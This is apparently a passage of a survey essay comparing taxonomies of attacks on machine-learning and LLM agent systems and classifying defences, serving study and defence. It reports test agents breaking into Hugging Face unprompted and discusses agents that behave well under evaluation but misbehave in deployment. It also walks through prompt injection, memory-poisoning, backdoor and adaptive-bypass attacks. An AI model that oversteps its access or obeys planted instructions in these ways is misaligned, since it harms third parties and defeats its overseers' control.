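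NIST's explanation doesn't cover the other overlaps, because those occur within a single goal. Black-box evasion (.025) is a kind of evasion (.022), and a clean-label backdoor (.021) is a kind of backdoor (.023), but NIST lists all four at the same level under integrity. An injected email that makes an assistant forward private messages fits two entries under privacy: indirect prompt injection (.015), which describes the method, and compromise of connected resources (.039), which describes the result.

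The supply chain poses a different problem because it is a route of attack listed among attackers' goals. An attacker might plant a backdoor in a road-sign classifier by editing its parameters, then publish the classifier for others to download. This attack is backdoor poisoning (.023), model poisoning against integrity (.026) and model poisoning through the supply chain (.051). The index is also inconsistent, giving model poisoning a separate number under each heading but data poisoning the same number throughout.

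The numbering also has gaps. Fine-tuning circumvention has no number, although SC Media lists it among the attacks in the new misuse class. Model extraction has a number only in the predictive branch, although the text also discusses it for language models. The number for "training data attacks" (.037) is listed under privacy but leads to a paragraph about poisoning during training. The index omits .016 and .017, which the text uses for availability attacks by indirect injection. NIST has acknowledged an error on the first page of the index and intends to correct it in a later revision.

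How much this matters depends on what people use the index for. NIST describes it as a navigation aid, and a reader looking up an attack and its countermeasures benefits from finding the attack in several places. But Vassilev also hopes that companies will use the index to build products that check compliance. A product that counts which index numbers an organisation has addressed would give separate credit for evasion and black-box evasion, but would count every kind of jailbreak as one item, because they share the number .018. The index does rather badly on the tests of exclusivity and agreement, but it remains useful as a shared list of names.

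### Sorting by place

Two taxonomies of 2026 organise attacks on language models differently. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) first classify vulnerabilities by where they arise in a system, using eight stages: data collection, pretraining, post-training alignment, packaging and supply chain, retrieval and memory, prompting and inference, tool use, and deployment and maintenance. They then record the attacker's capability, the mechanism, the security objective at stake and the layer where a defence could act.

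The supply chain fits naturally here because it is a stage and no longer has to be classed as a goal. Separating the stages also makes the word "poisoning" less ambiguous. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that an attacker may poison pretraining data, a document collection, a tool's description or an assistant's stored memories, and that each needs a different defence. Checking the training data, for example, would not catch a poisoned document uploaded after training.

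The survey's attack names are deliberately not mutually exclusive. In its example, an injected instruction, hidden in a poisoned document with unusual characters, makes the model reveal its system prompt and use a tool that has too many permissions. The NIST taxonomy would need several entries for this attack and would not show how they connect. With the survey's scheme, one can follow the attack from retrieval through prompting to the tool, and ask at each stage what might have stopped it. This suits system designers, but someone counting attacks by stage would count this one three times.

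Their list of objectives is less successful, because it does little to distinguish attacks that threaten nearly every objective. They add safety, privacy, fairness, accountability and agency control to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Agency control means keeping a model within what its user intended and its permissions allow. A table in the survey marks which objectives each of eleven families of attack most often threatens, and 42 of its 88 cells are filled. Tool misuse and supply-chain compromise have identical rows, with every objective marked except fairness.

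The same table lists jailbreaks under integrity and safety. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang say that jailbreaking usually means getting a model to break its safety policies, and that prompt injection means getting a model to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions. They add that jailbreaking "can be a subclass or goal" of prompt injection. NIST separates technique from goal more clearly by naming misuse as the goal.

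### Sorting by game

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, want definitions exact enough for proofs. They reduce every system, whether a classifier, a chatbot or an agent, to two procedures:

model = LEARN(corpus)

result = INFER(prompt, context, model)

Villa and colleagues use a set of switches called ATK to specify what the attacker may do. Separate switches let the attacker see the model, insert material during learning, and insert material during inference. The attacker plays a game against the system, in which a condition φ is true exactly when a result is correct, useful and harmless. They require completeness, meaning that the system satisfies φ when nobody interferes, and security, meaning that it withstands an attacker with the permitted switches. Because φ can combine several conditions, one game covers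 confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The switches are much clearer than terms such as "black-box", although the games have no setting for grey-box attackers. The difficulty is φ, which Villa and colleagues acknowledge is "not implementable" because no program can decide in general whether an answer is useful or harmless. Two people could therefore agree on every switch and still disagree about whether an attack succeeded. The formula for jailbreaks had the same problem, because its *J* is a rough substitute for one part of φ. The membership game that Salem and colleagues analysed avoids this problem, because the attacker wins by guessing a coin flip and anybody can check the result.

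They also accept that users, developers and regulators may want different conditions. NIST's new goal can therefore be restated in terms of whose condition an attack violates. A jailbreak satisfies the user's condition φ and violates the owner's, while an injected document usually violates both. A single φ for the whole system hides this difference unless someone specifies whose wishes it represents.

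Alongside the games, Villa and colleagues give an ordinary taxonomy that sorts attacks by entry point, phase, knowledge, goal, persistence and source. The source is the user, a third party or the supply chain, so they can distinguish direct from indirect prompt injection without naming them separately. The table compares the three schemes on four attacks.

| Attack | NIST | Hashemi Natanzi and Tang | Villa and colleagues |
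|---|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks a chatbot | Misuse, by query access | Prompting stage; integrity and safety | User, through the prompt; integrity |
| An injected email makes an assistant forward private mail | Privacy, by resource control | Retrieval, prompting and tool stages; six objectives | Third party, through the prompt; confidentiality |
| An injected web page makes a summary wrong | Integrity, by resource control | Retrieval and prompting stages; the same six objectives | Third party, through the prompt; confidentiality |
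| Someone publishes a model with a backdoor in its edited parameters | Integrity, by model control, and supply chain | Packaging and supply-chain stage | Supply chain; integrity, but no matching entry point |

The third scheme, by Villa and colleagues, misclassifies the wrong summary. Their comparison of attacks lists confidentiality as the only goal of prompt injection, but the web page reveals nothing confidential, and their own prose describes the wider group that includes prompt injection as violating integrity. They also classify prompt injection as transient, meaning limited to one session, but an assistant can save injected instructions in its memory or find them again in a shared document. Their scheme doesn't cover the published model either, because its only entry points are data and prompts, and this attacker used neither.

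Whether a model can be fully useful and also keep its training data confidential is a question that the formal approach raises and the other two taxonomies leave out. Villa and colleagues argue that it cannot, because answering questions well means revealing what it has learned. They propose either keeping private data out of the training set, or fine-tuning a model on it and letting only authorised people see the outputs. If they are right, some of the privacy attacks NIST lists, such as getting a model to repeat its training text, would result from choosing the wrong training data, and no later restriction on the model's answers could be relied on to prevent them.

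## Agents and whole systems

Suppose a company uses one language model in three products. The first summarises web pages, the second can also read the user's email, and the third can also look up customer records and send messages. A stranger plants an instruction in a web page, telling any model that reads it to pass on confidential data. The first product can at worst produce a bad summary. The second may put private text into an answer that only the user sees. The third can send customer records to the stranger. The model and the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability are the same in all three cases, so a threat model limited to these would describe the cases identically, even though their risks are very different.

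NIST's taxonomy includes attacks such as indirect prompt injection, but it covers agents only briefly and has no dimension for what a system is permitted to do. Three works from 2026 try to classify threats to the whole system.

### Permissions and instructions

An agent acts with authority that someone else has given it. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a "confused deputy", a 1988 term for a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. The more authority the agent has beyond what its task needs, the more harm a small mistake about instructions can do.

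An agent that is allowed to look up customer records and send email can leak a record by doing one after the other. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, calls this semantic privilege escalation. Access controls that check each tool call separately would not detect the leak, because each call is allowed.

Harm also depends on whose instructions the agent follows. Chu ranks the sources of instructions: first the developer, then the operator who deploys the agent, then the user, and last the environment, which includes web pages, files and the results of tool calls. Most agents don't mark tool results as ranking below the user's request, so they may treat a stranger's web page as if the user had written it. Chu goes too far in concluding that this flaw explains every attack on tool use in the survey, because the survey's tool-use category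 also includes agents that break into other people's software, and such an agent may be doing exactly what its user asked.

### Where the weakness lies

Chu divides an agent into seven layers, each resting on an assumption that an attacker can exploit.

| Layer | Assumption that can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation | The trained model is sound | A jailbreak gets round its safety training |
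| 2. Cognitive | The agent's own reasoning is sound | A false premise changes its plan |
| 3. Memory | Retrieved entries are reliable | An attacker plants a false entry |
| 4. Tool execution | Tool results are accurate | A web page contains instructions |
| 5. Multi-agent coordination | Other agents deserve the trust their role suggests | One compromised agent passes a jailbreak to the rest |
| 6. Ecosystem | Installed models, packages and tools are harmless | An email tool secretly copies messages to an outsider |
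| 7. Governance | The logs show what the agent was trying to do | Nobody can trace a harmful action to its cause |

Chu treats two parts of a system as separate layers if they need different controls and if a defence monitoring one cannot detect an attack on the other without extra equipment. From this Chu derives the theorem that a defence that reads only one layer's data gives no protection against an attack that exists only in another layer's data. The defence receives the same data whether or not the attack takes place, so it cannot detect the attack.

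The theorem is true but matters less in practice than Chu suggests, because many attacks don't stay in one layer. A planted instruction is a tool result when the agent reads it, a memory entry when the agent saves it, and part of the agent's reasoning when the agent retrieves it. A filter at any of these points might catch it. Chu accepts that dangerous attacks often cross layers, and cites this as a reason to defend every layer.

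Some attacks also fit several layers. Chu puts backdoors under the foundation layer, "sleeper agents" (models trained to misbehave on a trigger) under the cognitive layer, and backdoored models for download under the ecosystem layer. A published model with a backdoor could go under any of the three. It also had three entries in NIST's index, so sorting attacks by layer hasn't removed this overlap.

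Xu and colleagues first sort threats by source. *Endogenous* threats come from the agent's own flaws, *exogenous* threats come from outside attackers, and *interaction* threats arise as the agent deals with tools, its surroundings or other agents. They then assign each of 17 kinds of threat a main mechanism, the feature of the system's design that allows it.

| Mechanism | Endogenous | Exogenous | Interaction |
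|---|---|---|---|
| The model confuses data with instructions | | Indirect prompt injection, jailbreaking | |
| Stored information lacks controls | Losing track of context | Backdoors and poisoning | |
| Tools add authority | Faulty execution | | Failed or manipulated tool calls |
| The agent cannot verify what it observes | Misperception, misapplied knowledge | Adversarial examples | Abnormal perception |
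| Errors build up over long tasks | Weak reasoning, poor decisions, biased values | | |
| Groups of agents behave in ways no single agent explains | | | Four kinds of failure among agents |

The rows are more useful to a defender than the columns. An agent may muddle its own notes or an attacker may plant a false one, but better control of stored information should help in both cases. The older taxonomies covered only attacks, so they had no place for notes the agent muddled itself.

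The columns are harder to apply consistently. The survey discusses AgentPoison, an attack that plants entries in an agent's memory or document collection, under both misapplied knowledge, which is endogenous, and poisoning attacks, which are exogenous. Both classifications are reasonable, because the attack needs an outsider and a system that relies too heavily on its own memory, but a tally of threats by source would include it twice.

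### Getting into position

Chu describes the attacker along four dimensions, two of which are new. The other two are *knowledge*, which runs from black-box to white-box, and the *goal*, which is to violate confidentiality, integrity or availability.

*Position* describes the attacker's relationship to the system. An external attacker has no access and can only put content where the agent may find it. A semi-trusted attacker, such as a malicious user, has legitimate but limited access. A supply-chain attacker can tamper with a model, tool or software framework before the operator installs it. *Persistence* distinguishes an attack in a single interaction from a campaign over many sessions.

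The attacker's position largely replaces the attacker's capability. Position is easier to establish, but it omits detail that Biggio and Roli's set of permitted changes, Φ, would include. For example, someone who can post a short comment on a web page and someone who owns the whole site are both external attackers, although the owner can change far more of it. There is also no obvious position for a malicious developer, whom Chu includes in a separate list of six actors who might betray the system's trust.

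Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, treat the attacker's position in a system as something the attacker has to reach. They study the design of a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians and retrieves medical records. An orchestrator plans its tasks, calls outside services such as translators, and passes information to and from a language model. In an earlier study, they assigned threats to eight security boundaries in this system. The 2026 study starts from those assignments but reorganises the threats by whether the attacker wants to interfere with medical procedures (integrity), leak records (confidentiality) or disrupt access to them (availability).

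Each route to a goal starts with preconditions that give the attacker a foothold, followed by an execution step and an impact. The routes mix ordinary computer crime, such as stealing a password, with attacks on the model and manipulated prompts. The older scheme takes the attacker's knowledge as given, so a white-box attacker already has the model's parameters. Here, the attacker may first have to break into a server to get them, which a defender can try to prevent.

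The study also scores each path, using a formula that security teams apply to ordinary software flaws. A higher score means an easier attack. If *p*1, *p*2 and so on are alternative preconditions and *V* is the execution step, then

ease of path = min( largest ease among the *p*'s, ease of *V* )

The attacker picks the easiest way in, so the formula uses the highest precondition score. The attacker must also complete both stages, so the harder stage determines the path's score. For prompt injection, the five ways in score 3.89, 2.84, 2.84, 2.22 and 2.07, and the execution step scores 3.89, so the path scores 3.89. Guardrails on the execution step alone lower the path's score to 2.22. Hardening all five ways in lowers it to 1.62, and adding guardrails and human approval does not lower it further.

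These scores come from comparisons with known software flaws, since nobody attacked a real hospital system. Most of the undefended paths have an overall severity of about 7.5 out of 10, so the scores barely distinguish them. Nagaraja and Bahsi recommend using the scores to compare defences, which is more sensible than using them to rank the paths.

The comparison can still mislead, because the model requires one of the five ways in even for indirect injection. All five involve a malicious user, a stolen login or key, an infected computer or an intercepted connection, but someone can plant an instruction on a public web page without any of these. Stronger passwords and encrypted connections would do very little against that attacker, so the relevant score is the one for the execution step.

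### Attacks that wait

A planted instruction has one chance to work on a chatbot that forgets each conversation, but it may have many on an agent with a memory. Suppose the agent retrieves a planted memory entry in 5% of sessions and acts on it in 10% of those. The chance of harm in any one session is only 0.5%. If the agent runs 140 independent sessions a week, the chance of at least one harmful action that week is 1 − 0.995^140, or about 50%.

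Planting an entry in an agent's memory may not be difficult. Xu and colleagues describe the MINJA attack, in which the attacker only sends the agent ordinary queries, and Chu reports that it planted entries 98.2% of the time. That figure doesn't show how often the planted entries led to harm.

Chu sorts attacks into four classes by the gap between planting and harm. The fourth class has two quite different parts.

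| Class | Gap between planting and harm | Where a defender might find evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous | None | In a single call to the model |
| Session-persistent | Ends within the session | In that session's log |
| Cross-session | Spans at least two sessions, with the instruction saved in memory | Only by comparing sessions |
| Not tied to sessions: dormant | Lasts until a trigger appears, with the backdoor in the model or a component | Not in memory, and not in behaviour before the trigger |
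| Not tied to sessions: drift | No planted instruction, only a gradual change | In behaviour over hundreds of sessions |

Chu maps persistence onto these classes, but persistence is better treated separately. Someone who publishes a single malicious web page has acted once, though the harm may come weeks later. A user who tries a different jailbreak every day for a month is running a sustained campaign, though each attack is instantaneous. The first case requires checks on memory, and the second requires a limit on attempts or a ban.

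Crossing the seven layers with the four classes gives 28 cells. Chu sorted 116 papers into them, placing some in more than one, for 144 placements. The six cells that combine the top three layers with the two slowest classes make up 21% of the grid but contain only nine placements, about 6%. None of the ten security benchmarks in the survey tests either of those two classes.

Chu also says that the neglected cells contain the most severe threats, but doesn't measure severity. The count needs some caution because Chu sorted all the papers alone and put ambiguous ones in the lower layer and the faster class, which would make the neglected cells look emptier. The finding that benchmarks are lacking is firmer because it doesn't depend on that rule.

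### What remains of goal, knowledge and capability

| Scheme | What it keeps | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Chu | Goal and knowledge, with position largely replacing capability | Layers, persistence, and the gap between planting and harm |
| Xu and colleagues | Little beyond a note of whether each published attack is black-box or white-box | Source, mechanism, and failures with no attacker |
| Nagaraja and Bahsi | Goal, made specific to a hospital, with knowledge and capability as things to acquire on the way | The order of steps, ordinary computer intrusions, and the cost of defences |

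None of the newer schemes replaces the older threat model for testing a classifier. A designer who wants to compute an evasion attack still needs to know exactly which inputs the attacker can change, and by how much. The newer schemes help the designer decide, before that, where in a large system to look.

### One instruction, saved for a week

An employee asks a company's research agent to read a web page in which a stranger has hidden an instruction. The agent saves the instruction to its memory as if it were a useful fact about how to prepare reports. A week later, another employee asks for a report on some customers. The agent retrieves the instruction, follows it and sends the customers' records to an outside address.

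Chu gives a similar hypothetical example, in which a support agent reads a doctored receipt and six weeks later approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. In both cases, the agent appears to be doing routine reading in the first session and routine work in the second.

| Stage | Chu | Xu and colleagues | Nagaraja and Bahsi |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the page | Tool execution layer | Indirect prompt injection: data confused with instructions | Execution step: indirect injection |
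| It saves the instruction | Memory layer, cross-session | Poisoning: stored information lacks controls | Memory poisoning, made possible by unchecked shared memory |
| It sends the records | Tool execution layer again, and governance if nobody can trace the cause | Manipulated tool call: tools add authority | Impact: leaked records |

Chu's scheme classifies the attacker as external and black-box, with the goal of violating confidentiality. The attack is cross-session, so monitoring each session separately will fail and the defender needs to compare sessions. Chu recommends restricting who can write to memory, recording where each entry came from, and requiring several sources to agree before the agent saves anything. Requiring agreement should stop a claim that appears on only one web page, but it would also block many useful memories that have only one source, such as a user's preferences.

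Xu and colleagues' scheme gives a reason for each stage, though it doesn't record the week's delay. They warn that confusion between data and instructions may be a lasting weakness of language models, so it makes sense to assume that some planted instructions will get through. The company could therefore focus on the other two mechanisms, by keeping entries from web pages separate from trusted ones and easy to delete, and by removing the agent's permission to send records outside.

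Nagaraja and Bahsi's scheme doesn't include this exact path. Their tree for interference with medical procedures lists memory poisoning under orchestrator errors, while their tree for leaked records mostly covers hijacked sessions, shared caches and what the model memorised in training. But they allow the same steps to serve different goals, so an analyst could assemble the path from existing parts. Their defences for those parts include separating stored contexts, limiting who can write to them, and allowing the orchestrator to run only approved tasks.

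They also suggest using checksums or digital signatures to protect information passing between components. The entry would pass these checks because nobody altered it after the agent saved it. Recording that it came from an unknown web page would be more useful, provided the agent trusts such entries less.

All three schemes suggest tighter control over what enters memory. Restricting what the agent can send is probably the more dependable defence in this case, because it works even if the planted instruction gets past every earlier check. However, it also prevents the agent from sending records outside when an employee has a good reason to ask.

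### When nobody is attacking the agent

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, with no outside attacker directing them. Taxonomies from the schemes of 2006 and 2018 to NIST's describe someone who fools, corrupts, steals from or misuses a model. Here the agents were the attackers and another organisation was the victim, so questions about what the attacker knew about the model have no answer. Xu and colleagues could at least call the cause endogenous. Chu has a class called the agentic insider threat, for agents that go against human intentions because of how they were trained, and gives the attacker's position as "none". But the class fits poorly, because Chu defines such an agent as one that behaves well under evaluation and misbehaves only in deployment, and these agents misbehaved during a test. Taxonomies of attacks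 on models probably shouldn't include the case, because an attacker with no position and no knowledge would leave most of the dimensions blank and the classification of little use to a defender. An assessment of a whole system should include it, because a company has to decide what its agents can reach whether the danger comes from a stranger's instructions or from the agents themselves.

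## How defences are classified

Taxonomies group defences by when the defender acts and against whom, by the pipeline stage at which the defence works, or by the attack it is meant to stop. A grouping is most useful if you can predict from a defence's class which attacks it will stop.

### Biggio and Roli's tree

Biggio and Roli separate reactive defences, which counter past attacks, from proactive ones, which try to prevent future attacks. They divide proactive defences into *security by design*, which means building a system to withstand an attacker who knows everything about it, and *security by obscurity*, which means hiding information from an attacker who has to probe the system to learn how it works.

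| Branch | Assumed attacker | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Anyone whose attacks the defender has already seen | Collecting new attacks, retraining often, having experts check the classifier's decisions |
| Proactive, by design | White-box | Training on simulated attacks, robust optimisation, rejecting unfamiliar inputs, cleaning the training data |
| Proactive, by obscurity | Grey-box or black-box | Denying access to the model, using classifiers that are hard to copy, randomising outputs |

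*Retraining on collected attacks* is a typical reactive defence. Suppose spammers start writing "che4p", a word the filter has never seen. The defender collects examples from users' reports and from honeypots, which are services set up to attract attacks. An expert confirms the labels, and the defender retrains the filter. If 20 of 120 spams contain the new word and no legitimate email does, the word's raw score in SpamBayes is 1, the highest possible. The spammers then switch to "ch3ap", and the defender has to start again. This defence always responds after the attack, but nobody has to guess what spammers will do next. Biggio and Roli accept that it sometimes works better than a purely proactive approach.

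*Robust optimisation* belongs to security by design. Ordinary training chooses the parameters *w* to suit the training examples as they are, while robust optimisation assumes that an attacker will first change each example in the most harmful way allowed:

choose *w* to minimise the sum, over all training examples, of the largest loss(*y*, *f*(*x* + δ)) with δ no larger than ε

This is a min-max problem in which the attacker chooses δ to maximise the loss (the inner problem) and the defender chooses *w* to minimise that maximum (the outer problem).

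The toy spam filter from earlier gave "winner", "offer" and "meeting" the weights 2, 1 and −1 and subtracted 0.5. A second filter could use the weights 1.5, 1.5 and −1 and also subtract 0.5. Both give a message containing "winner" and "offer" a score of 2.5. If the spammer can change one word, the worst change lowers the first filter's score to 0.5 but the second filter's only to 1.0. On this message, robust optimisation would favour the second filter because its weights are more even.

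In 2009 Huan Xu and colleagues proved that, for linear support vector machines, solving the min-max problem is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the weights that depends on the assumed attack. The penalty is on the largest weight if the attacker can change a few features a lot, and on the total size of the weights if the attacker can change every feature a little. Designers had long used such penalties to keep classifiers simple, so their choice of penalty was in effect also a choice of threat model.

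Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network, so *adversarial training* approximates it. At each step, the trainer attacks the current model and trains it on the altered examples with their correct labels. Papernot and colleagues report that an early version cut a digit classifier's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, such models lost their robustness when tested with a different attack from the one used in training. Training with stronger attacks gives more lasting protection, and NIST now includes adversarial training among three classes of evasion defence that have proved resilient. It takes a lot of computation and usually makes the model less accurate on unaltered inputs.

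*Randomising outputs* belongs to security by obscurity. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether dropping a word lowers a filter's score, and the true effect is 0.1. If the filter adds fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, the attacker learns almost nothing from one pair of queries. But averaging the scores from 800 queries for each version of the message reduces the typical error in the measured difference to 0.05, half the size of the effect. The noise increases the number of queries the attacker needs but doesn't remove the weakness, so it is more useful if the owner also limits queries.

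Papernot and colleagues object that defences based on secrecy violate a principle of the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held that a system should remain secure even if its design becomes known. Secrecy can still help until someone discovers what is hidden. In tests by Suciu and colleagues, attacks on a malware detector mostly failed when the attacker didn't know some of its features.

The categories in Biggio and Roli's taxonomy of defences overlap. Retraining on attacks is reactive if the defender collected them and proactive if the defender simulated them, although the computation is the same. Ensembles, which combine several classifiers, appear under both security by design and security by obscurity. The taxonomy therefore classifies defences more by the defender's reasons for using a technique than by the technique itself.

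### Sorting by stage, and sorting by attack

Cinà and colleagues sort defences against poisoning by where in the pipeline they act. NIST's account of poisoning draws on their framework, and the defences it describes can be sorted the same way.

| Where the defence acts | What the defender does | A limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Removes suspicious examples (sanitisation) | Misses poison that is rare or resembles clean data |
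| During training | Limits the influence of any few examples, for instance by letting several models vote | Training several models costs more |
| After training | Inspects the model, tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger, then prunes or retrains the model | Often assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern |
| After discovering an attack | Traces it back to the training examples responsible | The attack has already worked |

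Classifying defences by stage shows who can use each one. A company that outsources training can inspect the finished model, but it can't rely on the contractor to remove poisoned data if the contractor is the attacker. The stage is less helpful for predicting whether a defence will work. RONI, the early SpamBayes defence, acts before training, and it stopped the dictionary attack but mostly failed against the focused one.

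NIST starts from the attack and lists mitigations for it. The table gives the main pairings and the reservations that NIST attaches to them.

| Attack | Main mitigations | NIST's reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Adversarial training, randomised smoothing, formal verification | All cost accuracy and computation |
| Availability poisoning | Sanitisation, robust training | Monitoring accuracy usually reveals the attack, but perhaps only after deployment |
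| Targeted poisoning | Access controls, records of where data came from, differential privacy | Notoriously hard to stop |
| Backdoor poisoning | Sanitisation, trigger reconstruction, model inspection | Newer kinds of trigger may get past them |
| Poisoned updates in federated learning | Rules for excluding suspicious updates | Determined attackers can design updates that pass |
| Membership inference, reconstruction | Differential privacy | Choosing the privacy level is difficult |
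| Model extraction | Query limits, detection of suspicious queries | Well-resourced attackers can get round them |
| Direct and indirect prompt injection | Safety training, filters, separating instructions from data | No full protection |

NIST's arrangement is the most convenient for someone who already knows which attack to expect. It also shows that sanitisation works better against some kinds of poisoning than others, which classifying defences by stage alone doesn't show. For prompt injection, NIST also suggests designing systems on the assumption that the model will sometimes obey an attacker. For example, a company might give a model fewer permissions if it reads strangers' documents than if it reads only the company's own.

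### What differential privacy protects

The form of differential privacy most common in machine learning adds a second parameter, δ, to the definition given earlier. It is roughly the probability that one record's influence exceeds the limit, a factor of e^ε. One way to achieve the guarantee is to add random noise to the gradients during training. Another is to train separate "teacher" models on different parts of the private data, label public data by a noisy vote among them, and release only a "student" model trained on those labels.

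The guarantee directly limits membership inference. In the coin-flip game described earlier, if δ is zero,

probability of a correct guess ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

| ε | Highest possible chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 19.61 | 99.9999997% |

NIST gives the last value of ε for the release of the 2020 US census. A guarantee this weak rules out almost nothing by itself, but the formula covers the worst case, and the actual leakage may be much smaller. NIST therefore also recommends testing, for example by planting artificial records in the training data and measuring how easily an attacker can detect them.

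Differential privacy gives no guarantee against model extraction, even though NIST lists both model extraction and membership inference under privacy. An attacker who copies the finished model also copies the effects of the noise. Differential privacy has also failed in tests against property inference, which is unsurprising, since its guarantee covers single records and not the training set as a whole.

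"Privacy defence" is a misleading name for differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single record on the model. It can therefore also help against some attacks unrelated to privacy, such as poisoning. With δ at zero, changing *k* records can raise the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(*k*ε). If ε is 0.1, ten poisoned records could raise the probability of a particular wrong output from 1% to at most 2.7%. With 250, the number of documents that planted a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the factor is about 70 billion and the guarantee is useless.

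### Gradient masking, or robustness that was obscurity

Some defences make the model's output almost flat around each training example, so the gradient is close to zero and an attacker who follows it can't tell which direction to take. Inputs that the model gets wrong still exist a little further away, and the attacker can find them with a surrogate model that lacks the flat regions.

*Gradient masking* disrupts the search for adversarial examples but leaves the model's mistakes in place. The distillation defence mentioned earlier is a well-known example. Papernot and colleagues conclude that attackers can get past any defence of this kind.

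Developers presented defences that rely on gradient masking as making models robust against white-box attackers, which would make them security by design. Biggio and Roli classify them as security by obscurity because they only hide information. It is hard to tell the two kinds apart from a description of the defence, or even from a standard white-box test, because the standard attack fails against both.

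*Obfuscated gradients* are a kind of gradient masking caused by the defence's design. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three types. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, for instance because the defence includes a step that has no gradient. Stochastic gradients vary because the defence randomises the input or the network. Exploding or vanishing gradients become too large or too small to use, often because the defence runs the network repeatedly on its own output.

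One sign of gradient obfuscation is that black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail, as *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains. A white-box attacker could always use the black-box attack, so this result means that the white-box test was too weak. Researchers began to treat the absence of five such signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that a defence that shows none of them may still rely on obfuscation.

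### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack is more informative than a checklist because its designer knows the defence and looks for a way round it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations that were said to withstand white-box attackers but had no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers got round all seven at least in part. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 more defences and urged researchers to design an attack for each new defence instead of relying on well-known attacks.

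Defences for language models have a similar record. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences against indirect prompt injection and bypassed all of them, with success rates above 50%. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and bypassed every one, most of them more than 90% of the time.

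Two of the 12 defences show how misleading a fixed test can be. Spotlighting marks part of the prompt so that the model can distinguish trusted from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark for agents had success rates as low as 1%, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Human testers also found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching.

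*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026) reported on nine configurations. The attacker was a language model that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the target model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was an output filter, an ordinary program that checks each response before the user sees it. It allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

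| Evaluation | Defences tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018 | 9, for image classifiers | 7 relied on obfuscated gradients, and all 7 failed at least in part |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13, against evasion | All 13 failed |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2025 | 8, against indirect prompt injection | All 8 failed |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 12, against jailbreaks and prompt injection | All 12 failed |
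| *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses*, 2026 | 9 configurations | All that relied on the model failed, and output filtering held |

These counts show that a good result against fixed attacks is weak evidence of robustness. They don't give the failure rate of defences in general, because researchers chose which defences to attack. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defences against prompt injection, reports that defences that do well on one benchmark often fail on others.

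The output filter's success also needs careful interpretation, because the test measured whether secrets leaked, and a program can find a known secret much more easily than it can recognise a misleading summary. Filtering replies to the user also doesn't stop an agent from sending an email. The result suggests that putting the check outside the model, where a prompt can't change its rules, helps, but only when a program can recognise the harm.

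The term "adaptive" covers attackers of very different strength. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker may query the defended agent for up to ten rounds. In the April study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, with only their default safety settings, revealed all their secrets within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but also revealed all of its secrets. A ten-round limit in that study would have made Claude look safer than it was. An adaptive evaluation therefore needs its own threat model that states how many attempts the attacker gets and what feedback it receives.

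### When one defence weakens another

The classes also tend to hide a defence's effects on risks it was not designed for. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) surveyed these unintended interactions and found that a defence against one risk can raise or lower exposure to others. They conjecture that the common causes are overfitting, in which a model fits its training data much better than new data, and memorisation of individual examples. A defence that changes overfitting or memorisation also changes how well attacks that exploit them work. They used this idea to predict two unstudied interactions and confirmed both by experiment.

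| Defence | Intended benefit | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent retraining | Catches new forms of evasion | Gives a poisoner regular chances to influence the model |
| Adversarial training | Resists evasion | Makes privacy attacks easier and can make the model less fair |
| Differential privacy | Limits membership inference | Limits some poisoning, but lowers accuracy |
| Explaining a model's predictions | Holds its owner to account | Helps attackers understand the model |

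*Amulet* (2025), a software library for measuring these interactions, gives adversarial training as an example of a defence that increases both privacy and fairness risks. The privacy risk may increase because the model learns to give the right answer for each training example and for everything close to it. This may make the model depend more on particular examples, and membership inference relies on signs of that dependence. Someone who chose adversarial training from a list of evasion defences would have no reason to expect these side effects.

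*Amulet* notes that two defences can conflict when combined, so that each protects less well than it would alone or the model becomes less accurate. For prompt injection, however, *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that several independent detectors are harder to evade than a stronger version of one, because the attacker has to get past them all at once. This depends on the detectors being independent, and NIST warns that a language model used as a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors.

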